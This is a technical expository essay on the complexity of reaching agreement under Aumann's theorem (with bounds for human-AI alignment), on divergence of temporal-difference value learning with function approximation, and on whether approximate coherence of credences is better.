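Suppose the card is the 1. Alice's posterior is 1/2, because the card could be the 1 or the 2. Bob's is 1/3, because it could be the 1, 2 or 3. Each can work out the other's posterior, yet the two differ. But Bob can't be sure that Alice knows his posterior, because he thinks the card might be the 3. If it were, Alice would think it might be the 4, in which case Bob's posterior would be 1.

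Alice and Bob can reach agreement by announcing their posteriors in turn, a procedure that John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied in 1982:

1. Alice announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said this whatever the card was.
2. Bob announces 1/3, so the card is not the 4. Alice already knew that.
3. Alice announces 1/2 again. If the card were high, she would now know that it was the 3 and would have said 0. Bob therefore concludes that it is low.
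4. Bob announces 1/2.

With finitely many states the procedure always ends, because every informative announcement rules out a state for someone. Once announcements stop being informative, the posteriors are common knowledge and the theorem applies. In the example, it is now common knowledge that the card is the 1 or the 2. In general, the states not ruled out by common knowledge divide into groups that Alice can tell apart. Her posterior is the same in every group, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge, so it equals the probability of the event in the whole set. Bob's posterior equals the same probability for the same reason.

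Besides honesty, the result relies on four idealisations: the agents end up agreeing exactly, talk for as long as it takes, have unlimited computing power and have a common prior. Even a short conversation requires a lot of computation, because Bob has to work out what Alice would have said in states that did not occur. If a state consists of n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ states to consider.

### Settling for close agreement

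Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that the conversation might last absurdly long, which would explain why honest and rational people still disagree. He found the opposite. Let E_A and E_B be Alice's and Bob's current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. They (ε, δ)-agree when

Pr(|E_A − E_B| > ε) ≤ δ

where the probability comes from their common prior. Aaronson proved that if they announce their estimates in turn, they reach this point after at most

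1/(δε²)

messages. To agree within 1/4 with a probability of at least 3/4, they need no more than 64 messages. To agree within 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.9, they need no more than 1,000. Halving ε multiplies the maximum by four.

The formula has no term for how much the agents know, so the maximum is the same for two experts who each know a billion facts as for two novices who each know ten. But exact agreement may require two agents who each know n bits to exchange all 2n of them.

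The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all possible states. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and revises his own, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two estimates. So as long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages. In the card example, the average rises from 1/4 to 1/3 to 3/8 and then stops rising.

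An estimate is a real number, so announcing it exactly might take infinitely many digits. Aaronson addressed this with another version of the procedure, in which Alice says only whether her estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private evidence. Each message then takes two bits. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), with a proven upper limit of 3,072/(δε²).

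*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that announce which action they think best, instead of their estimates. They can then exchange arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that require little communication.

Alice and Bob can also agree on an estimate that is inaccurate. Suppose the quantity is a randomly chosen function of everything they know between them. They would have to exchange about n bits to calculate it even roughly, but they can agree at once, because neither knows enough to move far from 1/2. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Aaronson's result leaves open the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. His guarantee of agreement also depends on the common prior being a good guide. If both agents start with the same badly mistaken prior, they can expect to agree but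 fail to do so.

### The cost of computing the messages

A limit of 64 messages is of little use if each message takes too long to compute. For agents with limited computing power, Aaronson first had to define honest agreement, since two agents can agree immediately by ignoring their evidence and both announcing 1/2. He required the agents to imitate ideal reasoners so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who could see their evidence and a transcript of the conversation, could hardly tell the difference.

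Aaronson let the agents calculate the quantity for any given state and draw random samples of the states that either of them considers possible. Alice can then estimate her expectation from a sample, much as a pollster estimates support for a party. But if her exact expectation lies very close to the boundary between "about the same" and "higher", she may need an enormous sample to choose the right message. Aaronson therefore had both agents add a little random noise to their announcements, which hides small errors. Ideal reasoners who add the same noise still agree within 2/(δε²) messages.

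The amount of computation, measured by how often the agents use the two abilities, again doesn't depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within 1/4 with a probability of 3/4, that expression is 262,144, and halving ε multiplies it by 64. Aaronson described the procedure as "still not practical" and expected that others could improve it considerably.

We therefore lose little by relaxing the first two idealisations, and the loss shrinks steadily as the conversation gets longer. Relaxing unlimited computation has so far worked only in theory. Aaronson's result is evidence against the idea that agreement must get harder as agents learn more, but nobody could use his procedure to settle an argument.

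### People, AI systems and many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, applied this analysis to alignment. A group of N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, must approximately agree about M objectives, each of which is a score between 0 and 1 for every possible state. Every pair of agents must agree about every objective. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi proves that in some cases any procedure has to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

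MN² log(1/ε)

even if the agents have unlimited computing power. The 2025 proof gives all the agents the same uniform prior, so differences between priors play no part in this cost. It also counts the bits for each pair of agents separately, which makes the N² hard to justify when a single broadcast can inform everyone at once.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The bound supports this only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. With a thousand objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, the expression comes to about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. An engineer would not regard that as a barrier. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values amount to a thousand objectives or an exponential number, which is a question about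 people.

The bounds become more worrying when the agents have different priors. Let D be the number of possible states for each objective, and let ν measure how far apart the priors are, with ν equal to 0 when there is a common prior. For one class of procedures, Nayebi proves a lower bound proportional to

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

This bound assumes that no message changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor per bit, that the agents start by finding a common prior in a particular way, and that their initial evidence has a particular structure. It is again a worst-case bound. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always succeeds. The agents exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, then follow Aaronson's method. For two agents and one objective, the number of messages is at most proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²).

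D appears in that expression because the agents start without a common prior. It doubles with every yes-or-no fact added to the description of the world, so the term that Aaronson's formula avoided returns and soon dominates the rest of the expression.

Reaching agreement takes far more work when agents have limited computing power. Nayebi considered two agents with a common prior and a single objective, set ε and δ to 1/2, and allowed the agents to imitate ideal reasoners poorly. Nayebi estimated that they would need about 10 to the power of 19 trillion uses of the basic abilities. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so a much faster one may exist. But Nayebi proves that procedures based on sampling can need a number of samples exponential in D. The proof uses an example in which two priors differ only slightly, over a state so rare that samples almost never include it. How much the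 disagreement matters then depends on how bad that state would be.

### Why more conversation does not fix different priors

Suppose Alice's prior credence that a new drug works is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, and neither has any evidence the other lacks. Their announcements contain no information, so their credences will stay 0.8 apart however long they talk and compute. New evidence can bring them closer if they agree on its strength. If a trial gives a result that is 1,000 times more likely if the drug works than if it doesn't, Alice's credence rises to 0.9999 and Bob's to 0.991. But getting that evidence requires an experiment, which is a different resource from the communication and computation that Aaronson's agents are short of.

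Small differences between priors do less harm. In 2013 Ziv Hellman, who introduced the measure of distance that Nayebi uses, proved that when two agents' expected gains from a bet are common knowledge, the distance between their priors limits how much both can expect to gain. Nearly common priors therefore give nearly Aumann's result. The remaining shortfall depends on how far apart the priors are, and more time to talk or compute may not reduce it.

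*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the assumption of a common prior instead of weakening it. It requires each party's predictions to be calibrated over a long series of cases, so that events the party gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Engineers can check this by comparing past predictions with outcomes, but they have no way to inspect two people's priors.

### Where priors come from

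The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann thought that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions disagree strongly about probabilities. He didn't consider this evidence conclusive, since these people might suspect each other of systematic bias in reasoning.

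If people shared a common prior, their conversations would be very different from real ones. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she would say 90%. She should then expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%. Aaronson still found different priors hard to defend. He argued that whatever made two people's priors diverge, such as their teachers or friends, their priors were the same before it affected them. Following an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, he extended this reasoning to differences in DNA, and asked why anyone should trust an opinion they would have reversed if they had been born with other genes.

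Hanson made the argument precise in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He gave each agent a pre-prior, a set of credences that also covers how everyone came to have the priors they have. An agent is pre-rational if its prior p for any event E matches its pre-prior q once it takes into account which priors everyone received:

p(E) = q(E | the priors that everyone received)

Suppose Alice is confident in the drug because she inherited a gene for optimism, and Bob doubts it because he inherited one for pessimism. If Alice accepts that inheritance was a lottery unconnected with the drug, the gene she received is no evidence about whether the drug works. Pre-rationality then requires her prior to be the same whichever gene she inherited, but hers depends on the gene. The same is true of Bob. If their pre-priors also agree about the drug, pre-rationality requires them to have the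 same prior.

Hanson concluded that pre-rational agents with different priors must disagree about where those priors came from. For example, Alice might believe that optimists are more common in worlds where drugs work. His argument makes many ordinary disagreements look unreasonable, but it derives a common prior by assuming that the agents' pre-priors agree sufficiently, which is similar to assuming a common prior.

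Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, raised a more practical objection. Suppose Alice accepts the argument and realises that her 0.9 came from a genetic lottery. She now knows that her prior and pre-prior conflict, but the condition doesn't specify which to change or what to change it to. She may not even have a pre-prior. Dai pointed out that expected utility theory has the same gap, because it describes an agent with a prior and a utility function but offers no guidance to someone who lacks them. He didn't think this was necessarily fatal to Hanson's idea, but it troubled him that researchers had put so much more effort into defining rationality than into explaining how to become rational.

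## Value learning: from a table of states to a function that generalises

A reinforcement learning program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. If it has a separate memory entry for every situation it could face, its estimates provably approach the correct values, even if they start out wrong. No program has that much memory for a realistic problem. In the 1990s, researchers found that when a program uses less memory, its estimates can grow without limit, even on trivial problems.

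### A memory entry for every state

A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, such as a chess position, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state s under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from then on:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces a reward's weight to about 35%. The value function assigns a value v(s) to every state s, much as an evaluation function scores chess positions. Whether the rewards reflect what the designer wants is a separate problem.

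The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. An agent that knows how its environment works can use this equation to calculate values by dynamic programming. It fills a table with guesses, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the average of the next reward plus γ times the guess for the next state. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.9, less than 1% of the largest original error remains after 44 sweeps.

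An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can use temporal-difference (TD) learning. Each time it moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it makes the update

v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]

This update moves the estimate for s a fraction α of the way towards the target r + γv(s′). The target itself contains an estimate, v(s′), so the agent is using one estimate to improve another, which is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step instead of waiting for the final outcome.

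Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The table now has an entry for each action in each state, and the target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy while following another, such as one that explores at random. This is called off-policy learning, whereas on-policy learning is about the policy that produced the data. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

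A table of values for chess would be impossibly large, like Shannon's dictionary of positions. Designers therefore replace the table with a function that calculates each state's value using far fewer adjustable weights than there are states. The function can be linear, meaning a weighted sum of features of the state, or it can be a neural network. It generalises because adjusting a weight to correct the value of one state also changes the values of other states, including some that the agent has never visited.

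### Two states and one weight

Suppose state A always leads to state B and every reward is 0, so the true value of both states is 0. The function has a single weight, w, and gives A the value w and B the value 2w. It can represent the truth exactly, with w = 0. If the agent learns only from the move from A to B, each TD update is

w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

When γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 10, B's estimated value is 20, so the target for A is 18 and w rises to 10.8. That raises B's estimated value to 21.6 and the next target to 19.44, so the error grows from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, w has grown about 2,200-fold, to 22,000. A smaller α slows the growth but can't stop it, because the multiplier exceeds 1 whenever γ is more than 1/2.

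In a table that started with the same values, by contrast, A's entry would have risen from 10 towards 18 and stopped there, because B's entry would have stayed at 20. That value would still have been wrong, because the agent had learned nothing about what follows B. Once the agent began updating B as well, both entries would have gone to 0.

Learning about B also helps when the two states share a weight, but only if the agent does enough of it. Suppose B leads back to itself with a reward of 0. With the same γ and α, each update from B lowers w by 4%, while each update from A raises it by 8%. For w to shrink, the agent must update B more than about twice as often as A. An agent that follows the process will do so, because it leaves A once and then stays in B. If the agent instead samples the two states equally often, w still grows.

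When γ is 0.99, B needs more than 24 updates for each update of A. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through this case with 99% of the data from A, and describes the correct answer as a repelling equilibrium. w stays at 0 if it starts there, but moves away from 0 if it starts at any other value.

Giving the function more than one weight for two states is not enough to keep the weights from growing without limit, as Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original as having five outer states that all lead to a single inner state, with the agent sampling all six equally often. A later version has seven states and eight weights, so the function can represent any table of values. All the rewards are 0, yet the weights still grow without limit, however small the step size, and even if the program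 calculates the exact average update instead of relying on random samples. Unlike a table's entries, the function's values share weights.

### When learning with a function converges

Some researchers had proved that TD learning works, and others had found that it diverges. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) explained that the difference was in how the agent sampled states. They proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if the agent evaluates a fixed policy with a linear function and updates states as often as the policy visits them.

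The theorem also limits how wrong the final answer can be. It covers a family of methods with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the agent bootstraps after a single step, and when λ is 1 it uses only actual rewards. The bound, which also appears in a shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, is

final error ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest achievable error

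Both errors are averages over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, and the smallest achievable error comes from the best choice of the function's weights. When γ = 0.9, the multiple is 10 for λ = 0, 1.9 for λ = 0.9, and 1 for λ = 1. If the function can represent the true values exactly, the smallest achievable error is 0 and the agent learns them exactly. Better features therefore reduce the accuracy lost by giving up the table, although one-step bootstrapping with γ = 0.99 allows an error up to 100 times the minimum.

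In the proof, the agent first calculates new targets, which shrinks the errors by a factor of γ or better, and then fits the function to those targets. The fit can enlarge the errors again unless it weights each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it. In the two-state example, fitting w to A's target alone turns w into 1.8w, which moves B's value from 2w to 3.6w, so the fit adds more error than the new target removed. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any sampling frequencies that differ from the policy's own, there is a process and a linear function for which one-step TD learning diverges.

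Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts Baird's example with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, which used a neural network and bootstrapping but learned on-policy, from games against itself. The survey's claim that any two members of the triad are safe together is too strong for nonlinear functions, because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also found a case in which TD learning diverged on-policy. They had to contrive the function and did not know whether neural networks could fail in the same way, so they presented the example as a reason to be careful with nonlinear functions, not to avoid them.

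Each member of the triad is hard to give up. Without function approximation, the agent must go back to a table of states. Without bootstrapping, it must wait for complete outcomes, which vary more and so take more data to average. If it learns only on-policy, it must discard its old experience whenever its policy changes, and it can't learn from recordings of people or other programs.

### Gradient methods

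According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the divergence arises because bootstrapping methods do not, in general, minimise any fixed quantity. When the agent adjusts w to reduce its error at A, it treats the target as a constant, even though the target also depends on w.

Baird's fix, the residual gradient method, takes that dependence into account. It performs gradient descent on the squared difference between the two sides of the value equation, changing the weights in the direction that reduces the squared difference fastest. In the two-state example, the difference is 0.8w, and each update multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.8², or 0.936. After 100 updates, w has fallen from 10 to about 0.013.

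The method always converges, but often to a different answer from TD learning. It can also learn the wrong values when outcomes are random. Suppose that state X leads to Y or Z with equal probability, and that Y always ends the game with a reward of 1 and Z with a reward of 0. If γ is 1, the correct values of X, Y and Z are 1/2, 1 and 0. An agent that minimises the squared error on each transition it sees will arrive at 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, even with a table, because it moves the values of Y and Z towards the value of X. To avoid this, it needs two independent outcomes from the same state, which a simulator can supply but ordinary experience usually can't.

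From 2008, Sutton, Hamid Maei and others developed gradient methods that need only one outcome. These methods converge off-policy with linear functions, but they need a second set of weights with its own step size. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues observed that practitioners had not widely adopted such methods and that researchers had mostly not extended them to nonlinear functions.

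### Target networks

Practitioners instead used a fix that has no such guarantee. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in its best-known form in 2015, learned to play many Atari video games from screen images, although it combined all three members of the triad. It stored past experience in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it, so much of its data came from older policies. It took the value estimates for its training targets from a target network, a copy of the main network whose weights stayed fixed between periodic updates.

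In the two-state example, freezing the copy at w = 10 keeps the target at 18, so w approaches 18 and stops, as a table entry would. The next refresh raises the target to about 32. If the copy is refreshed every 100 updates, w grows by a factor of 1.8 between refreshes, rather than by a factor of 2,200. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the target network slows the divergence but does not prevent it. It also slows learning, because the targets are always somewhat out of date.

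To find out how often deep networks diverge in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond that bound soft divergence. Among runs that used ordinary Q-learning without a target network, 61% showed soft divergence. The rate was 94% for those that bootstrapped after one step and 21% for those that bootstrapped after ten.

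The trouble arose partly because Q-learning takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which favours overestimates, as in Nau's game trees. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another. About 10% of runs showed soft divergence in the version that used a target network to estimate the value.

No run diverged without limit. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The same happens in the two-state example if the function gets one extra adjustable parameter, u, so that the estimated value of A is w(1 + u) and that of B is w(2 + u). The values first grow and then settle at 0. Agents with unrealistic estimates usually played badly, though some played reasonably well, probably because their estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

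With ordinary Q-learning, soft divergence rose from 53% of runs with small networks to 67% with larger ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a more flexible function should behave more like a table. Despite diverging more often, the larger networks got better scores. The networks had at most 512 units in the main hidden layer, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment could not settle what happens at scale.

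### Normalisation instead of a frozen copy

The two-state example diverges because B's feature is twice as large as A's, so a change in w moves B's value twice as far as A's. If a designer rescales both features to 1, both states have the value w, and each update from A multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.99, so w shrinks towards 0.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) does something similar inside a neural network, by rescaling a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proved that LayerNorm, together with a penalty on large weights, makes TD learning converge without a target network or replay buffer, including with off-policy data and nonlinear networks. LayerNorm limits the size of the features whatever policy produced the data, and the penalty handles the remaining instability in the final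 layer.

The guarantee holds only if the network is wide enough, its weights stay within fixed limits, and the data come from an unchanging distribution. A learning agent's data don't meet the last condition, because they change as its behaviour changes. A strong penalty also pulls the answer towards 0, so Gallici and colleagues recommend using it sparingly. Even if the weights converge, the estimated values can still be wrong, and the theorem has no equivalent of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound on the final error.

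LayerNorm with a small penalty stabilised learning on Baird's counterexample, and LayerNorm alone was enough in every other experiment. Gallici and colleagues built a program called PQN around LayerNorm, and it reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of DQN, up to 50 times faster, though it needed more frames of play.

We can't attribute this to normalisation alone. PQN learns from many copies of the game running in parallel under its current exploration policy, so its data are closer to on-policy than DQN's. It also bootstraps less, and on Atari a λ of 0.65 worked much better than a λ of 0. PQN therefore reduces two parts of the triad, off-policy learning and bootstrapping, as well as normalising the third, the function approximator.

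### Does the problem persist at scale?

Large networks can still diverge. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with Soft Actor-Critic, a method in which one network chooses actions and others, the critics, estimate the values of those actions. They gave the critics layers of 2,048 units without normalisation and made four updates for every step of experience. A monitor stopped any run whose training error or value estimates exploded. It stopped 17 of 32 runs with a two-legged walker within 80,000 steps.

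LayerNorm reduced that number to 0, but the median reward was also lower. The setup was a stress test, and critics with a more usual 256 units per layer stayed bounded over 40,000 steps, even with 16 updates per step. The monitor ended each run at the explosion, so it is unknown how many would have recovered, as many of the Atari runs did.

More often, the estimates stay finite but extra resources fail to improve them. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, gave standard methods up to a billion recorded transitions from simulated robots, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, such as gaps in the data and the need to learn from images. All four methods they tested failed completely at the hardest of the four tasks, which involved moving eight cubes. Using larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, improved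 results on some tasks but not enough to master them.

Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of times that one estimate depends on another. They tested this with a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the right action in each of a long series of states, and any mistake returns it to the start. In a lock with 4,096 states, one-step bootstrapping passes an estimate back about 4,096 times, adding some error each time. Bootstrapping after 64 steps reduces this to 64. As the lock got longer, performance fell faster with one-step bootstrapping. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) likewise reports that one-step TD learning never solved any of five tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to cross a giant maze. This failure differs from the one in the two-state example because errors can accumulate along a chain without exploding.

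Results on network size are mixed. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DQN and Rainbow performed worse with deeper and wider networks. But in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), poor targets harmed larger networks less than they harmed small ones. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) showed that small experiments can predict the results of larger ones, though its models were relatively small.

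Some obstacles depend on the type of network. *TQL* (2026) attributes the poor scaling of transformers, the networks behind language models, to a collapse in their attention mechanism, and makes larger value networks work by preventing this collapse. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) improved PQN's results with larger networks by using more data per update once the policy had become stable. These successes make a fixed limit on network size unlikely, but each needed a new component in addition to more memory.

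In *RL without TD learning*, Park (2025) proposes replacing the TD update. His algorithm estimates the value of a long route by combining estimates for its two halves. A route of 4,096 steps then needs, in principle, only 12 rounds of combining, so errors have far fewer opportunities to accumulate.

Most practitioners have given up off-policy data and kept or dropped bootstrapping as convenient. According to *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, most real-world successes of reinforcement learning have come from on-policy methods. These methods need new data after every change of policy, which is easy to collect when a program plays Go against itself or a language model attempts another mathematics problem, but much harder when a robot has to act in the physical world.

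## Coherent beliefs: whether closer to the ideal is better

A value learner's estimates have to agree with one another, because the value of each state depends on the value of the next. An ideal agent's credences must also be coherent. No bounded agent can keep all its credences coherent, so many philosophers advise getting as close as possible. This advice assumes that being nearly coherent brings most of the benefits of being coherent.

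### Two arguments for coherence

Suppose Carol has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. Her credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so they are incoherent.

If Carol acts on her credences, she will consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that incoherent credences always allow a Dutch book, and others later proved that coherence rules one out.

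The other argument is about accuracy rather than money. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between an agent's credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains, Carol's score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is the same if it stays dry. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, she would score 0.50 in both cases. She can therefore work out, without knowing the weather, that those credences are more accurate than her own. One set of credences accuracy-dominates another when it is more accurate in every possible case. Beginning with James Joyce in 1998, philosophers have proved for a wide range of scores that every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, and that no coherent set is dominated.

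Neither argument determines which coherent credences Carol should adopt. Credences of 0.99 and 0.01 would pass both tests, even if she had no reason to expect rain.

### Why full coherence is out of reach

Carol can check her two credences by adding them up, but checking a large set is much harder. A detective might be certain of several hundred statements such as "Ann is honest, or Bob is lying, or Cy is honest". These credences are coherent only if some combination of honest people and liars makes all the statements true. Finding such a combination is the satisfiability problem, and the time every known method needs can grow exponentially with the number of people. Checking coherence is therefore NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class have no fast general method.

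Updating on evidence is just as hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, the diagrams of probabilistic influence that Pearl developed. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993), Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is also NP-hard in general, even if the answer may be wrong by any fixed amount less than 0.5. A limit just under 0.5 is very loose, because a program that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

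To see why, suppose a fast program could do it. We build a network in which a coin toss decides whether each person is honest, give the program the evidence that all the detective's statements are true, and ask for the probability that Ann is honest.

1. If the answer is above 0.5, the true probability is above 0, so Ann is honest in at least one combination that fits the statements.
2. If the answer is 0.5 or less, the true probability is below 1, so she is lying in at least one such combination.
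3. We fix Ann accordingly, add this to the evidence, and ask about Bob, then Cy, and so on.

One question per person is enough to find a combination that fits every statement, if there is one. A fast approximation would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij applied such results to psychology in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). Critics had objected that brains lack the computing power for Bayesian inference, and psychologists who model thought this way had often replied that brains approximate it. Kwisthout and colleagues pointed out that the approximations are also intractable unless the problems are restricted, and asked modellers to state which restrictions make the inference feasible.

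These proofs concern the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. Inference is fast in networks shaped like trees. With no evidence to account for, 10,000 simulations of a network will usually estimate a probability to within 0.01. Simulation works poorly when it almost never produces the observed evidence. If only one combination of 300 people fits the detective's statements, a random simulation has one chance in 2³⁰⁰ of finding it. A bounded agent can therefore be coherent about some subjects with little computation, but no known method will keep it coherent, or even close, about everything.

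### Measuring the distance

Zynda (1996) argued in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality* that an unattainable ideal can still guide us if we can say what counts as a better approximation to it. For example, no machinist can cut a perfect cylinder, but a part that is closer to one usually fits better. To make the same case for coherence, we need a way to measure an agent's incoherence and a reason to think that less of it is better.

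De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, measure the distance from an agent's credences c to the nearest coherent credences p:

I(c) = min d(c, p)

One choice for d is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes needed in each credence. Carol is 0.2 from coherence, because she could lower both credences by 0.1. This matches the $0.20 that she lost to the bookmaker. For any set of credences, the distance equals the most, in dollars, that a bookmaker can be sure of winning, provided that no bet has a stake of more than $1. (Without a cap, he could make the loss as large as he liked by raising the stakes.) An agent who halves this distance therefore halves her largest guaranteed loss.

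In earlier work, De Bona and Staffel proved a similar result for accuracy. If an incoherent agent moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences, using a distance derived from the accuracy score, every step makes her more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. If Carol goes halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, her score improves from 0.52 to 0.505 in both kinds of weather. The proof assumes that the score is convex, meaning that the score at any point on the line is no worse than a weighted average of the scores at its two ends. Since the coherent end scores better than the start in every case, so does every point between them.

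The same move also reduces the sure loss, because going halfway to any coherent credences at least halves the distance from coherence. Carol's sure loss falls to $0.10. The approximation thesis is therefore partly right, since an incoherent agent can always become more accurate and less exploitable at once.

However, the direction in which Carol moves matters. If she instead moves halfway towards 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, which are also coherent, her credences become 0.75 and 0.35. This halves her sure loss, but if it stays dry, her inaccuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.985.

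Comparing two people's credences is harder still. Dave has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in no rain, so he is only 0.05 from coherence. He scores 0.03 if it rains, which is much better than Carol, and 1.53 if it doesn't, which is much worse. Neither dominates the other, so the result about straight lines doesn't establish that Dave's credences are better.

Dave still misses out on less guaranteed accuracy than Carol does. Carol would be certain to improve her Brier score by 0.02 if she switched to 0.5 and 0.5, and no other switch would guarantee her more. Dave's largest guaranteed improvement is only 0.00125. For a broad class of scores, the largest guaranteed improvement always equals the agent's distance from coherence, when we derive the distance from the same score, so a more coherent agent always misses out on less guaranteed accuracy.

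It is an open question whether that makes Dave's credences better than Carol's. Passing up a guaranteed extra $90 seems to be a worse mistake than passing up a guaranteed extra $1. But the person who makes the worse mistake may still end up richer if she had better options to begin with. Nobody has given a conclusive argument that more coherent credences are better in general.

### What happens when incoherent agents learn

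Evidence can change an agent's distance from coherence, and Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* argues that the change can depend on chance. Suppose two agents are about to toss a coin and don't know its chance θ of landing tails. Each agent's credences over the possible values of θ form a curve, and the credences are coherent when the area under the curve is 1. Agent A's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area, and agent B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, so B is closer to coherence.

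After the toss, each agent multiplies the curve by θ if the coin landed tails, or by 1 − θ if it landed heads. This is Bayes' rule without the usual last step of rescaling the curve so that the area under it is 1.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

If the coin lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes B. Babic objects that a judgement about which agent is more rational shouldn't depend on a coin toss when both agents responded to it in the same way. The example shows that luck can change their ranking, not that learning drives an agent away from coherence, since both end up at least as close to coherence as they began.

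Babic leaves out the rescaling step because it would erase the incoherence he wants to study. But without it, even an agent who starts with a coherent flat curve has a total of 1/2 after one toss, so this way of updating makes coherent agents incoherent too. If the agents do rescale, B becomes coherent whichever way the coin lands, but A can become coherent only after heads. He concludes that it matters whether an agent's credences can be rescaled, but that further differences in degree of incoherence don't matter. In his example, though, only an infinite total prevents rescaling. Statisticians do use curves with infinite totals as starting points, but a person with a finite list of credences between 0 and 1 can't have an infinite total.

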